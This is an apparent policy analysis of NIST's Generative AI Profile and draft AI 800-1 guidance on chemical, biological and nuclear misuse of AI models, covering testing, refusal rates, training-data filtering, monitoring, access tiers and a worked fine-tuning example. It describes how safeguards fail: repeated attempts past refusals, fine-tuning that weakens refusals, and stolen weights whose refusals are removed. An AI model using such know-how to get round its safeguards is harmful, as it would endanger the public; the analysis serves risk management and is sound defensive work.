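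Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) went further than NIST in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, a University of California, Berkeley guide mainly for developers of the largest models. The guide incorporates actions from the Profile. The minimum steps they expect of its users include risk-tolerance thresholds and go/no-go decisions. These steps fall under Map 1.5 and Manage 1.1, two AI RMF subcategories that NIST left out of the Profile's tables.

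The AI RMF is also firmer than the Profile about stopping. In a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote, NIST recommended in 2023 that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" where "catastrophic risks are present", until the organisation can manage the risks. GV-1.3-006 repeats most of that passage's list of circumstances but replaces "catastrophic risks are present" with "large-scale risks could occur". The new wording is broader because a possible risk is enough, but the action advises the organisation only to re-evaluate its risk tolerances. GV-1.3-007 adds that it should have a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. NIST says that the AI RMF's advice still applies, so a company that follows both documents should stop when catastrophic risks are present, though one that reads only the Profile might conclude that having a plan is enough.

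A developer can carry out a plan to halt if it runs the model on its own servers, because it can switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, it can stop distributing them but cannot recall the copies, so the decision to halt an open model has to come before release. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NIST that adding safety measures after publication is "very difficult to impossible".

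### Security experts and whistleblowers

In GV-2.1-004, NIST suggests involving national security professionals when a system "may raise national security risks". Their help is most useful for nuclear weapons, because much of the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers is classified. Anthropic's arrangement with the National Nuclear Security Administration is an example of such involvement. But the advice applies only once a company has recognised the possible risk, which companies without security experts are the least likely to do.

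GV-2.1-005 suggests protecting whistleblowers who act on "reasonable belief" when the organisation breaks the law or poses a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety. These are different standards of proof. A trial with eight people in each group might lead an employee to reasonably believe that a model was dangerous, but the danger would not be well substantiated. Under a strict reading, that employee would be unprotected. Most worries about CBRN weapons are of this kind, severe but uncertain. Under a more generous reading, the employee needs only a reasonable belief that good evidence exists. A company could remove the doubt by protecting any good-faith report about weapons. It would also have to decide who receives such reports, since NIST does not say.

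### What the tests would show

About half of the CBRN actions concern testing. The table gives the main ones and the kind of evidence each would produce.

| Suggested action | What NIST suggests | Evidence it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.2-002 | Internal and external evaluations of capabilities and safety measures, before and after release | Scores for the model alone, repeated over time |
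| MS-1.3-002 | Red-teaming and similar exercises with suitable experts | Examples of harmful help, usually without a comparison group |
| MS-1.1-005 | Evaluating new ways to measure CBRN and other risks | Possibly better benchmarks or trials |
| MS-2.3-004 | A purpose-built testing environment, such as NIST's Dioptra software | Scores obtained under controlled conditions |
| MS-2.6-006 | Checking how the system handles requests for help with weapons | Refusal rates |
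| MS-2.6-007 | Regular evaluation of ways around the safety measures | How often and how easily the safeguards fail |
| MP-4.1-008 | Re-evaluating risks when someone adapts a model to a new field | A comparison of the model before and after |

None of the 15 testing actions calls for a comparison group, which is needed to calculate uplift. The closest mention is in an appendix, which lists field testing, including "structured, randomized experiments", as one kind of structured feedback. MS-1.3-002 covers "other structured human feedback exercises", so a trial comparing novices with and without a model would count, but readers have to connect two passages 20 pages apart to discover this.

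Most companies would probably carry out GV-1.2-002 with benchmarks, because they are cheap and easy to repeat. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in its response to a NIST request for information that developers may train their models to do well on a particular test. In a related action, MS-2.5-001, the Profile advises against judging a model's abilities from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". That action lacks the CBRN tag, although it would apply to the MIT classroom exercise that NIST links to in its CBRN section.

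The refusal rates that MS-2.6-006 would produce measure the safeguards and are only weak evidence of what information the model contains. A high refusal rate can also make the safeguards look stronger than they are. If a model refuses 99.9% of weapons requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so MS-2.6-007, which covers getting around the safeguards, is a necessary addition.

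GV-1.3-003 sensibly suggests a test plan and a response policy before anyone develops a highly capable model. Its wording is strange, though, because the tests are to find out whether "the model may misuse CBRN information or capabilities", while Section 2.1 of the Profile is about misuse by malicious people. NIST probably meant that the model might enable misuse. The literal reading, that a model might pursue a weapon by itself, is not absurd for systems that can run software and place orders, but testing for that requires a different experiment that observes what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. A company that copies the sentence into its own policy should change the wording.

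GV-3.2-005 is a single sentence recommending "threat modeling to anticipate potential risks". In its comment on the draft, M3AAWG, an industry group that works against online abuse, had asked for greater emphasis on threat modelling and more on national security risks. The action does not mention the attacker's skills or the steps of an attack. Without those, a company cannot tell whether to test how well a model teaches beginners or how much time it saves a chemist.

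GV-3.2-001 also suggests independent evaluations in proportion to the risk. IAPS, an AI policy institute, was more specific in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*. It wanted outside testers to have enough access, independence, expertise and resources to examine a model properly.

Four of the testing actions refer to "structured public feedback", which suits testing for bias or offensive content better than testing for weapons risks. In the appendix, NIST says that red-teaming by the general public can work better with large groups. A large public exercise on weapons would teach some participants things they should not know. The 31 actions include no advice on vetting testers or keeping dangerous results secret. Barrett and colleagues do say that a developer can responsibly leave some details out of public documents to reduce misuse, especially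 if auditors can see those details.

### Training data in the draft and the final text

Hogan Lovells' *US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues draft guidance* (2024), a law firm's summary, reports more than 400 actions in the April draft, so NIST cut the list by about half in three months. In its comment on the draft, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security identified four actions on CBRN information in training data. The table compares the Center's descriptions with the closest actions in the final text.

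| Draft, as the centre described it | Final text |
|---|---|
| GV-1.2-005: policies to ensure that training data does not include CBRN information | No equivalent under Govern |
| MP-4.1-009: data policies that address disclosure by removing CBRN information from training data | MP-4.1-005: data policies "in consideration of" several risks, among them "disclosure of inappropriate CBRN information" |
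| MS-2.6-002: assess levels of CBRN information in training data | MS-2.6-002: assess its "existence or levels" |
| MG-3.1-007: review training data for CBRN information | MG-3.1-004: take "reasonable measures" to review it and, "where appropriate, remove it" |

The centre was paraphrasing, so small differences in wording may mean nothing, but the larger change is clear enough. In the draft, organisations were to keep CBRN information out of training data, while in the final text they are to consider it, look for it and remove it where that seems appropriate. A company could therefore review its training data, remove nothing and still say that it had followed the advice.

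The softer wording has the advantage of being achievable. CBRN information, broadly defined, includes much of chemistry, medicine and nuclear engineering. No developer could ensure that a model's training data contained none of it, and a model trained without it would be of little use to a doctor treating a poisoned patient.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security objected that the four actions covered only one stage of a model's life, and wanted actions for training, deployment and the period after release as well. It also doubted that excluding data from training would remain effective in models with public weights. The developers of Evo, the predecessor of the genome model Evo 2, had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. Less than a month after its release, other people had trained it further on the protein shells of a group of viruses that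 infect humans. Scientists use those shells in gene therapy, so the case is not evidence of harm, but it shows that others can quickly undo a developer's decision to exclude data.

Hugging Face (2024), which hosts open models for download, viewed the draft more favourably. It praised the actions on CBRN, including research into realistic threat scenarios (MS-1.1-012) and monitoring how people use a model (GV-4.2-010). If those actions were meant for CBRN risk, the centre was wrong to describe the draft as concerned only with training data. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and it thought, citing the RAND and OpenAI studies, that realistic threats from the technology of the time were low, but its list of actions is still a useful correction to the centre's description.

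The final text resolves most of the objection about stages. Only three of the 31 actions concern training data, and the others include tests before release and monitoring after it. The centre also asked that organisations evaluate specific capabilities, such as hands-on tutoring, the use of specialised design tools and the control of automated laboratories, but none of the 31 actions mentions them.

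### Experiments on removing hazardous text

When NIST wrote the Profile, there was little evidence on whether removing hazardous text from training data would make a language model safer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text on dual-use biology. The models trained on filtered data scored much lower on proxy tests of biological threat knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

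More importantly, the filtered models resisted learning about biological threats even when the researchers trained them further on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of related text. Safeguards added after the original training were far easier to undo. This durability is an advantage for open models, whose refusals are easy to remove.

It also seems to contradict the later result from Maiwald and colleagues, who restored almost all of a filtered protein model's lost performance with few resources. The two experiments used different kinds of model, different data and different measures of success, so both could be right. O'Brien and colleagues' figure also reflects only the most retraining they tried, and someone with more data and computing power might get further.

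The same experiment revealed a more basic weakness in filtering. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example because a search tool had found it. If a model can search the internet, filtering therefore protects least against the danger NIST describes, which is that the model could help someone analyse public information.

Anthropic reported a similar experiment in August 2025 that covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Removing harmful text from the training data reduced a model's accuracy above chance on questions about these weapons by 33%, with little effect on its other abilities. On questions with four options, where guessing scores 25%, a fall from 34% to 31% would count as a one-third reduction by this measure. Neither experiment measured uplift, so there is much stronger evidence that filtering removes knowledge than that it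 would hinder an attacker.

Removing the most hazardous text from training data under MG-3.1-004 is worth doing, particularly before releasing an open model. The action is of little use to a company that adapts someone else's model, because that company can filter only the data it adds.

### Monitoring after release

The NIST Generative AI Profile suggests checking outputs for CBRN-related content (MG-2.2-005), monitoring systems after release, and evaluating how well the monitoring works (MG-4.1-002). This would provide evidence of what people actually ask for, which no test can provide. The main difficulty is picking out attackers, because almost no users are planning an attack.

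Suppose that ten conversations in a million involve a real attempt to make a weapon, and that a filter catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations. It will produce about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its warnings will be correct. The company needs staff who can tell real attempts from false alarms, and it should report the false alarms as well as the share of attempts caught, but NIST doesn't mention either step.

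Monitoring also requires the company to host the model, so this advice, like the plan to halt, does little for open models.

### Actions without the CBRN tag

Some of the most useful safeguards against weapons misuse are in the Profile but lack the tag:

- content filters that stop harmful outputs (MG-3.2-005)
- checks that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, has not weakened the safeguards (MS-2.7-008)
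- staged release, in which a developer gives access to a few people before everyone (MG-1.3-001)
- protection against theft or exposure of the model's weights (MS-2.7-001)

The last omission is the most serious because someone who steals a model's weights can remove the refusals and escape the monitoring, which defeats several of the actions tagged CBRN. NIST tags the omitted action with information security and three other risks, so a large company's security team would probably find it anyway, but a smaller company that sorted the tables by CBRN would miss it.

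The tagged actions also don't cover incident response. IAPS had asked NIST to recommend incident response plans for dangerous capabilities, including CBRN, and thresholds for using those plans. The Profile's several actions on incident response all carry other tags. In Section 2.1, NIST advises monitoring what data and tools an AI system can connect to, but none of the 31 actions mentions such connections. The closest action in the Profile is MP-2.2-002, on how a system interacts with external networks, which NIST tags only with information integrity.

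In NIST's defence, the tags only link actions to risks, so a company can still use actions that aren't tagged for CBRN risk. The tagging also looks more careless than deliberate. Besides using the two variant names, the profile tags GV-1.4-002 with "Civil Rights violations", which is not one of the twelve risks. NIST later described fuller practices in separate draft guidance for developers, which has an appendix on chemical and biological misuse.

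### A worked example: a model for chemistry support

Suppose a company sells laboratory chemicals and cleaning products. It downloads an open language model, fine-tunes it on its manuals and past customer questions, and offers the model to customers through its website. The company and all the figures are invented.

The company first decides which actions apply to it. NIST says that not every action is relevant to everyone, and GV-1.3-003, on highly capable models, is a matter for the original developer. Barrett and colleagues suggest that an organisation should take on the tasks for which it has much better information or ability than others in the chain. The original developer is better placed to find out how much weapons knowledge the model contains, and the company to find out what its own changes have done.

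Next it considers misuse. Under GV-1.3-001, it puts the system in a higher risk tier than an ordinary help desk because customers will ask about hazardous substances. It lists the uses it won't accept (MP-1.1-004) and publishes them in a policy (GV-1.4-002). Before testing, it decides that the model must refuse at least 98% of weapons requests (GV-1.3-002), and it names the manager who can switch the system off (GV-1.3-007).

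The staff then review the manuals and customer questions for anything that would help someone make a weapon (MG-3.1-004). A warning about which cleaning products never to mix is also information about making a toxic gas. They keep these warnings because without them the model may give a customer dangerous advice, and they remove two old documents that have no use in customer support. MS-2.6-002 suggests assessing the original model's training data. The staff can't do this because the model's developer did not publish the data, and they record that too.

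The company now tests the model under MP-4.1-008 and MS-2.6-006. It hires an outside evaluator, who provides the weapons questions, keeps them private, and reports only the results. The original model refuses 297 of 300 requests (99%), and the fine-tuned one refuses 270 (90%), a gap much too large to be chance. Training on thousands of helpful answers about chemicals has unintentionally weakened the safeguards by making the model more likely to answer any request.

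Since 90% is below the limit, the company does not release the model. It adds a content filter, and the evaluator tests the system again with 300 new questions, so that it cannot pass just because the filter was adjusted to the old ones. The system refuses all 300. As a rule of thumb, when there are no failures, three divided by the number of questions gives the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Here that is 1%, which meets the company's limit of 2%. A limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000 questions without a failure.

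The filter also blocks 30 of 200 ordinary safety questions, so the staff adjust it until it blocks only four. The evaluator then repeats the weapons test, because a looser filter might let more through. The evaluator also looks for ways around the safeguards (MS-2.6-007). After release, the system handles 50,000 conversations a year. If the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of them, a chemist on the staff has to read about five a week, which is manageable.

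By the end, the company has these records:

| Stage | Suggested actions | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Considering misuse | GV-1.3-001, MP-1.1-004, GV-1.4-002 | Risk tier with reasons, list of unacceptable uses, published policy |
| Setting limits | GV-1.3-002, GV-1.3-007 | Dated limit, name of the manager who can switch the system off |
| Preparing data | MP-4.1-005, MS-2.6-002, MG-3.1-004 | Version of the data, documents removed and why, note on the original model's unpublished data |
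| Testing | MP-4.1-008, MS-2.6-006, MS-2.6-007, MS-2.7-008 (untagged) | Results for each version, evaluator's name, dates |
| Releasing | GV-1.3-002, MG-3.2-005 (untagged) | Signed decision, filter settings |
| Monitoring | MG-2.2-005, MG-4.1-002 | Log of flagged conversations and what the chemist decided |

The company would still not know how much its model could help an attacker compared with the internet, and an uplift trial would cost more than the product is worth. But it would know that its changes had made the model less safe and that a filter had corrected the problem. That filter came from an action without the CBRN tag, as did the most direct advice to check the safeguards after fine-tuning.

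## NIST's later draft guidance on chemical and biological misuse

NIST wrote the Profile for every kind of organisation, and the Profile's advice on testing for weapons risks is brief. NIST drafted separate guidance for the companies that build the largest models, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). NIST's AI Safety Institute released the first draft alongside the Profile in July 2024 and the second on 15 January 2025. The guidance is voluntary and concerns only deliberate misuse, such as the development of CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.

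More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In the second draft, NIST emphasized marginal risk more, gave more advice to developers of open models, and added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse, but not one on radiological or nuclear weapons.

### The seven objectives

Both drafts have seven objectives, which begin before a developer trains a model and continue after its release.

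The developer starts by writing threat profiles. In the second draft, NIST suggests that each one identify the attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks a model could help with, and the harm itself. Because the model does not exist yet, the developer estimates its abilities from similar models already in use. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, compared with what the attacker could do using existing tools. None of the testing actions in the Generative AI Profile mentions this comparison.

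Next, the developer plans how to manage the risk. In the first draft, this meant setting a limit for each threat profile, and in the second, matching each expected ability to suitable safeguards. The third objective is to protect the model's weights from theft. If a model's safety depends on secrecy, NIST advises against developing it until the developer has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft.

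For measurement, NIST recommends starting with automated tests that need few resources, which may be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are worrying or unclear, the developer runs tests that need more resources. Testers should try to get the model's best performance, for instance by giving it tools or training it further, and allow for attackers who might try harder than they did. Red teams then attack the safeguards. If a red team uses a harmless substitute task, that task should be at least as easy as the real one, because failing at a harder task would not show that an attacker would fail at the real one.

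NIST recommends that developers add safeguards, gather evidence that they work, and estimate the remaining risk before deciding on release. After release, developers should monitor use, ideally with automated scanning followed by human review, and prepare for incidents. NIST also suggests paying outsiders who find flaws and promising not to sue researchers who act in good faith. The last objective is to publish regular reports on risks and safeguards, leaving out details that would endanger the public.

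### Attackers and barriers in the appendix

NIST's 16-page appendix on chemical and biological misuse distinguishes states from non-state attackers and gives three examples of the latter: an organised violent group with some money, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone person or small group with little expertise. The executive order that prompted both documents emphasised non-experts, who fit only the last example.

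NIST also divides the barriers to an attack into technical, operational and motivational ones. Technical barriers include a lack of laboratory skill, operational barriers include a lack of equipment, materials or money, and motivational barriers include the belief that an attack would be too difficult. A model could weaken that belief by making a complicated process look manageable, which is close to Gopal and colleagues' argument that apparent feasibility affects behaviour. NIST suggests that trials record changes in participants' confidence and motivation. This is worth doing, but a volunteer's enthusiasm for a harmless task is weak evidence of anyone's willingness to carry out an attack.

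The developer chooses which scenarios to study closely by considering how severe the harm would be, how much the model would add to what the attacker can already do, and how likely it is to help overcome the barriers. In a hypothetical example, a model raises a trained group's chance of success from 60% to 70% and a novice's from 1% to 10%. The increases are almost equal in percentage points, so their importance depends on how many attackers of each kind exist and how often they try. NIST expects government agencies to know more about attackers, and developers to know more about models, and wants them to share what they know. A developer without government contacts would have to rely on outside experts and the few recorded attacks.

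### The evaluations that NIST recommends

NIST describes four kinds of evaluation in the appendix:

- automated benchmarks, usually with hundreds or thousands of questions
- assistant tasks, in which the model gives guidance on a specific piece of work
- expert assessment, in which specialists question the model or judge its answers
- uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the model

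NIST considers uplift studies generally more reliable than expert assessment because they measure what people can actually accomplish. These studies can cover computer-based tasks, planning a whole attack without any physical work, or practical laboratory work. NIST calls laboratory studies the most comprehensive and the most resource-intensive.

Its advice on designing these studies addresses several weaknesses of the early trials. NIST wants samples large enough "to rule out concerning effect sizes", which RAND's and OpenAI's trials were mostly too small to do. It also recommends testing participants' skills instead of relying on their own accounts, giving them several attempts at laboratory tasks, and looking closely at the best performers, since a few very capable people may pose a serious risk even if the average gain is modest.

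When testing the real task would be too dangerous, NIST suggests a safe substitute, such as making a harmless virus with similar techniques. The large laboratory trial of 2025 used such a substitute and allowed repeated attempts, but so few people completed its core tasks that the result could not rule out a doubling of the success rate. A trial can therefore follow NIST's design advice and still give an imprecise answer.

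Developers with little money can compare their model with a better-understood one. In NIST's example, laboratory studies have shown that model A gives enough help to matter, and model B scores significantly lower on laboratory questions. The developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable, but this reasoning is weak because B could score well below A and still be dangerous. It would be safer to compare B with a model already shown to give little help. If B did no better than that model on several relevant tests, the developer would have some reason to be reassured. The method is also of little use to the developer of the most capable model, because there is no equally capable model to compare it with.

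NIST advises caution when tests give conflicting results, since missing a dangerous ability could have severe consequences. It also warns that test tasks much simpler than the real one are often of limited use, because leading models already match experts on them. This problem has become worse since NIST gave the warning in January 2025.

### Limiting access by type of task

NIST sorts seven categories of task by the balance of benefit and harm, and suggests different access rules for each level.

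| Level | Tasks | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed dual-use | Finding and combining scientific knowledge | Basic identity checks and monitoring |
| High-impact dual-use | Laboratory help, laboratory automation, acquiring or making agents, designing agents | Also proof of an institutional affiliation, and closer monitoring |
| Predominantly harmful | Turning an agent into a weapon, evading biosecurity checks | Very restricted access and continuous monitoring |

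The main risk the Profile describes for language models, that they could help people analyse public information, falls into the first level. This is reasonable, because the same ability is useful to nearly every scientist and student. The middle level would be harder to apply because it includes ordinary laboratory troubleshooting, so a strict company might refuse to help a capable amateur with a harmless experiment. Anthropic's later division between Fable, which anyone can use, and Mythos, which organisations must apply for, works on a similar principle.

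Access rules work only while the developer controls the model. For open models, NIST suggests that developers offer the model through their own service to learn about its effects before they publish the weights.

### Design tools and the 2024 request for information

NIST mostly leaves specialised design tools out of AI 800-1. The main text applies to dual-use foundation models, defined as having at least tens of billions of parameters. In the appendix, NIST says that evaluating specialised models typically requires other methods, and a footnote places them outside the appendix's scope. But NIST does recommend testing whether a language model can operate such a tool or teach someone else to. Such tests would address Sandbrink's concern that language models could make design tools accessible to more people.

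NIST had already begun to consider the tools separately. On 4 October 2024, its AI Safety Institute published a request for information titled *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*. The request defined these models as ones that can help analyse, predict or generate new sequences, structures or functions in chemistry or biology. The definition sets no minimum model size, and NIST's examples include autonomous experimental platforms as well as protein design tools. It therefore covers both the small models and the automated laboratories that are borderline cases in the Profile.

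The questions were in five groups:

1. How can evaluators assess what the models could do and the risks they pose?
2. How can developers reduce misuse, for example through choices about training data or access?
3. What happens when the models work with one another, with language models or with automated laboratories?
4. How might they strengthen or weaken existing protections, such as the screening of DNA orders?
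5. What further research and cooperation does the field need?

In one of the replies, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) warned that evaluation methods were immature. It wanted NIST to define dangerous levels of ability before designing tests for them. These levels might have to differ between models of proteins, genomes and small molecules, and they would need to be specific enough to test for but not so specific that they could show an attacker what to aim for. EBRC also recommended measuring uplift with and without safeguards, which the best-known studies of design tools did not do.

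EBRC wanted tests of models working together, because models that each pass a safety test could still be dangerous in combination. It also noted that existing evaluations did not correlate well with success in the laboratory, so a test could make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

EBRC's account of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of biological molecules, shows why access controls are difficult in academic science. DeepMind at first let people use the model only through its own service, with a limit of ten submissions a day. Many academics objected that this prevented proper peer review and conflicted with open science. DeepMind then released code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the weights. As another way to influence developers, EBRC proposed that a panel of AI and biosecurity experts review applications for public money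 to build potentially dangerous models.

NIST had said only that replies "may inform" its approach, and had not promised separate guidance. Six weeks after the 3 December deadline for replies, it published the second draft of AI 800-1, which still excluded the specialised models. In March 2025, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security still described the guidance on these models as forthcoming.

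### The disagreement over biological models

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security commented on the first draft in *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It argued that some biological models were now large and general enough to count as dual-use foundation models. Its main example was ESM3, a family of protein models whose largest member has 98 billion parameters. The center wanted NIST to say explicitly that AI 800-1 applied to such models and to add a section about them.

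ESM3 clearly meets the size condition, but the evidence that it meets the condition on dangerous abilities is weaker. The center inferred a possible danger partly from the developers' decision to remove viral data from the open version's training set, a step developers might take only as a precaution. The center also acknowledged that no public study had evaluated how much such models increase the risk of misuse.

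The open version is also small, with under two billion parameters. Guidance that covered only the largest biological models would therefore apply to the 98-billion-parameter version but not to the one anyone can download and retrain. In its comment on the second draft, EBRC (2025) warned that the models posing the largest threat might not meet the definition of a foundation model. It supported the appendix as written, and thought that chemical and biological models deserved their own report and a parallel effort with scientists.

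The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed the appendix in its *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), but still disagreed about scope. It supported separate guidance on biological models but wanted AI 800-1 to cover the largest ones too, with cross-references between the two documents. EBRC's approach suits small tools better, but only if NIST writes the separate report. The center's approach would give developers of the largest biological models some guidance in the meantime.

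### Dangerous tests and accidental harm

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out in 2024 that testing a design tool can itself create a danger. Red teams usually test whether a chatbot will pass on dangerous knowledge that experts already have. When testing a design tool, they might produce a new harmful design, and they would have to make and study it to be certain that it worked. The center recommended using harmless substitutes, and feared that developers would otherwise feel pressure to prove in a laboratory that a worrying result was real.

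In the second draft's appendix, NIST says that organisations "typically find it valuable" to use safe substitutes when the task involves making dangerous agents. In 2025, the center wanted NIST to recommend outright that developers avoid realistic tests on dangerous agents that can spread. The center was right to press the point, because NIST also says that laboratory work closely matching the real task typically gives the most reliable evidence, which a conscientious developer could read as encouragement to run such tests.

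The center also wanted more attention to accidents, since most users mean no harm. A model might give a well-meaning scientist instructions for something that turns out to be toxic. NIST mentions unintentional harm in one sentence of the appendix, although the main text excludes it.

The center also proposed giving groups in an uplift trial versions of the model with different levels of protection, to test whether safeguards reduce risk. This would provide much better evidence than refusal rates alone. But each version would need its own group of participants, and it has been hard to make even two-group trials large enough. EBRC's only suggested change to the appendix was to pair NIST's task categories with methods of evaluating them. That would help a developer who knows what to worry about but not how to test for it.

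### The status of the draft and NIST's later work

NIST does not appear to have finalised AI 800-1. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), last updated on 17 January 2025, lists it as a second public draft. NIST's announcement of that draft, updated in February 2025, invites comments until 15 March. Executive Order 14110 was revoked five days after the second draft appeared, but NIST had also cited the National AI Initiative Act as a basis for the work, so the revocation did not by itself rule out a final version.

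The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Before then, the institute and its British counterpart had tested models' biological abilities in pilot studies. NIST reports in the second draft that the models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could run code and use biological software. Tests without such tools may therefore underestimate a model's abilities.

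The center's stated priorities are now mainly economic and strategic. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, including wider adoption of American AI, competition with China, protection of American AI from adversaries, and secure deployment. The list does not include chemical or biological risk by name, although secure deployment could cover it. NIST's list of the center's work in 2026 includes evaluations of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a joint project with the UK AI Security Institute.

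The evidence of work on chemistry is clearer. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark that came out of a February 2025 research agreement with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. "CAISSI" stands for the center's newest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

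*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that tests whether language models give help that could serve either legitimate research or harm, and where their safeguards fall short. The center and other government experts advised on its scope and question categories. The benchmark is a useful addition because most published tests concern biology. It tests models' answers rather than people's performance, although Scale's paper on it has "uplift" in the title.

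The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Until the White House publishes the framework, outsiders cannot check whether it includes limits on help with chemical or biological weapons.

### How each document defines an acceptable risk

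The Profile and both drafts of AI 800-1 let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, but they differ in what the developer has to decide and when. The Profile suggests minimum thresholds as part of the "go" or "no-go" decision but doesn't say what they should measure. A company could therefore set a minimum refusal rate without ever estimating how much its model helps an attacker.

The first draft of AI 800-1 is much more specific. NIST advises developers to set a risk limit for each threat profile, considering how much the model might lower the cost of an attack, increase the number of people capable of it, or increase its scale. Developers should then release the model only if the remaining risk is within that limit, and consider leaving a margin of safety, with a larger margin for more severe or less certain risks.

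In the second draft, NIST replaces the limit for each threat profile with a written case that the safeguards are adequate. The developer should still consider its risk tolerance and record why the risk falls within it. But NIST now describes the margin of safety as a buffer between the estimated risk and the real risk, rather than between the estimated risk and the developer's limit. NIST also changed the heading of the practice on release from "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed" to "Adopt appropriate deployment strategies based on misuse risk assessments". NIST's announcement of the second draft does not mention these changes.

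Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a harmless substitute task with the internet alone and 8% succeed with a new model, an uplift of three percentage points. Under the first draft, the developer might have set a limit of four points for novice attackers, with a margin of two. The estimated uplift would then have to be two points or lower, so the developer would change or delay the release. Under the second draft, it could release the model if it made a good written case that its safeguards and monitoring were adequate. Under the Profile, it could skip the trial and approve the release because the model refused 99% of weapons requests.

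The second draft's approach has some merit, because nobody can estimate the chance of a rare attack precisely, and a good written argument may be more informative than a doubtful number. But the first draft better protects against a developer adjusting the standard to fit its results, because the developer has to commit to a limit before it knows whether its model will pass.
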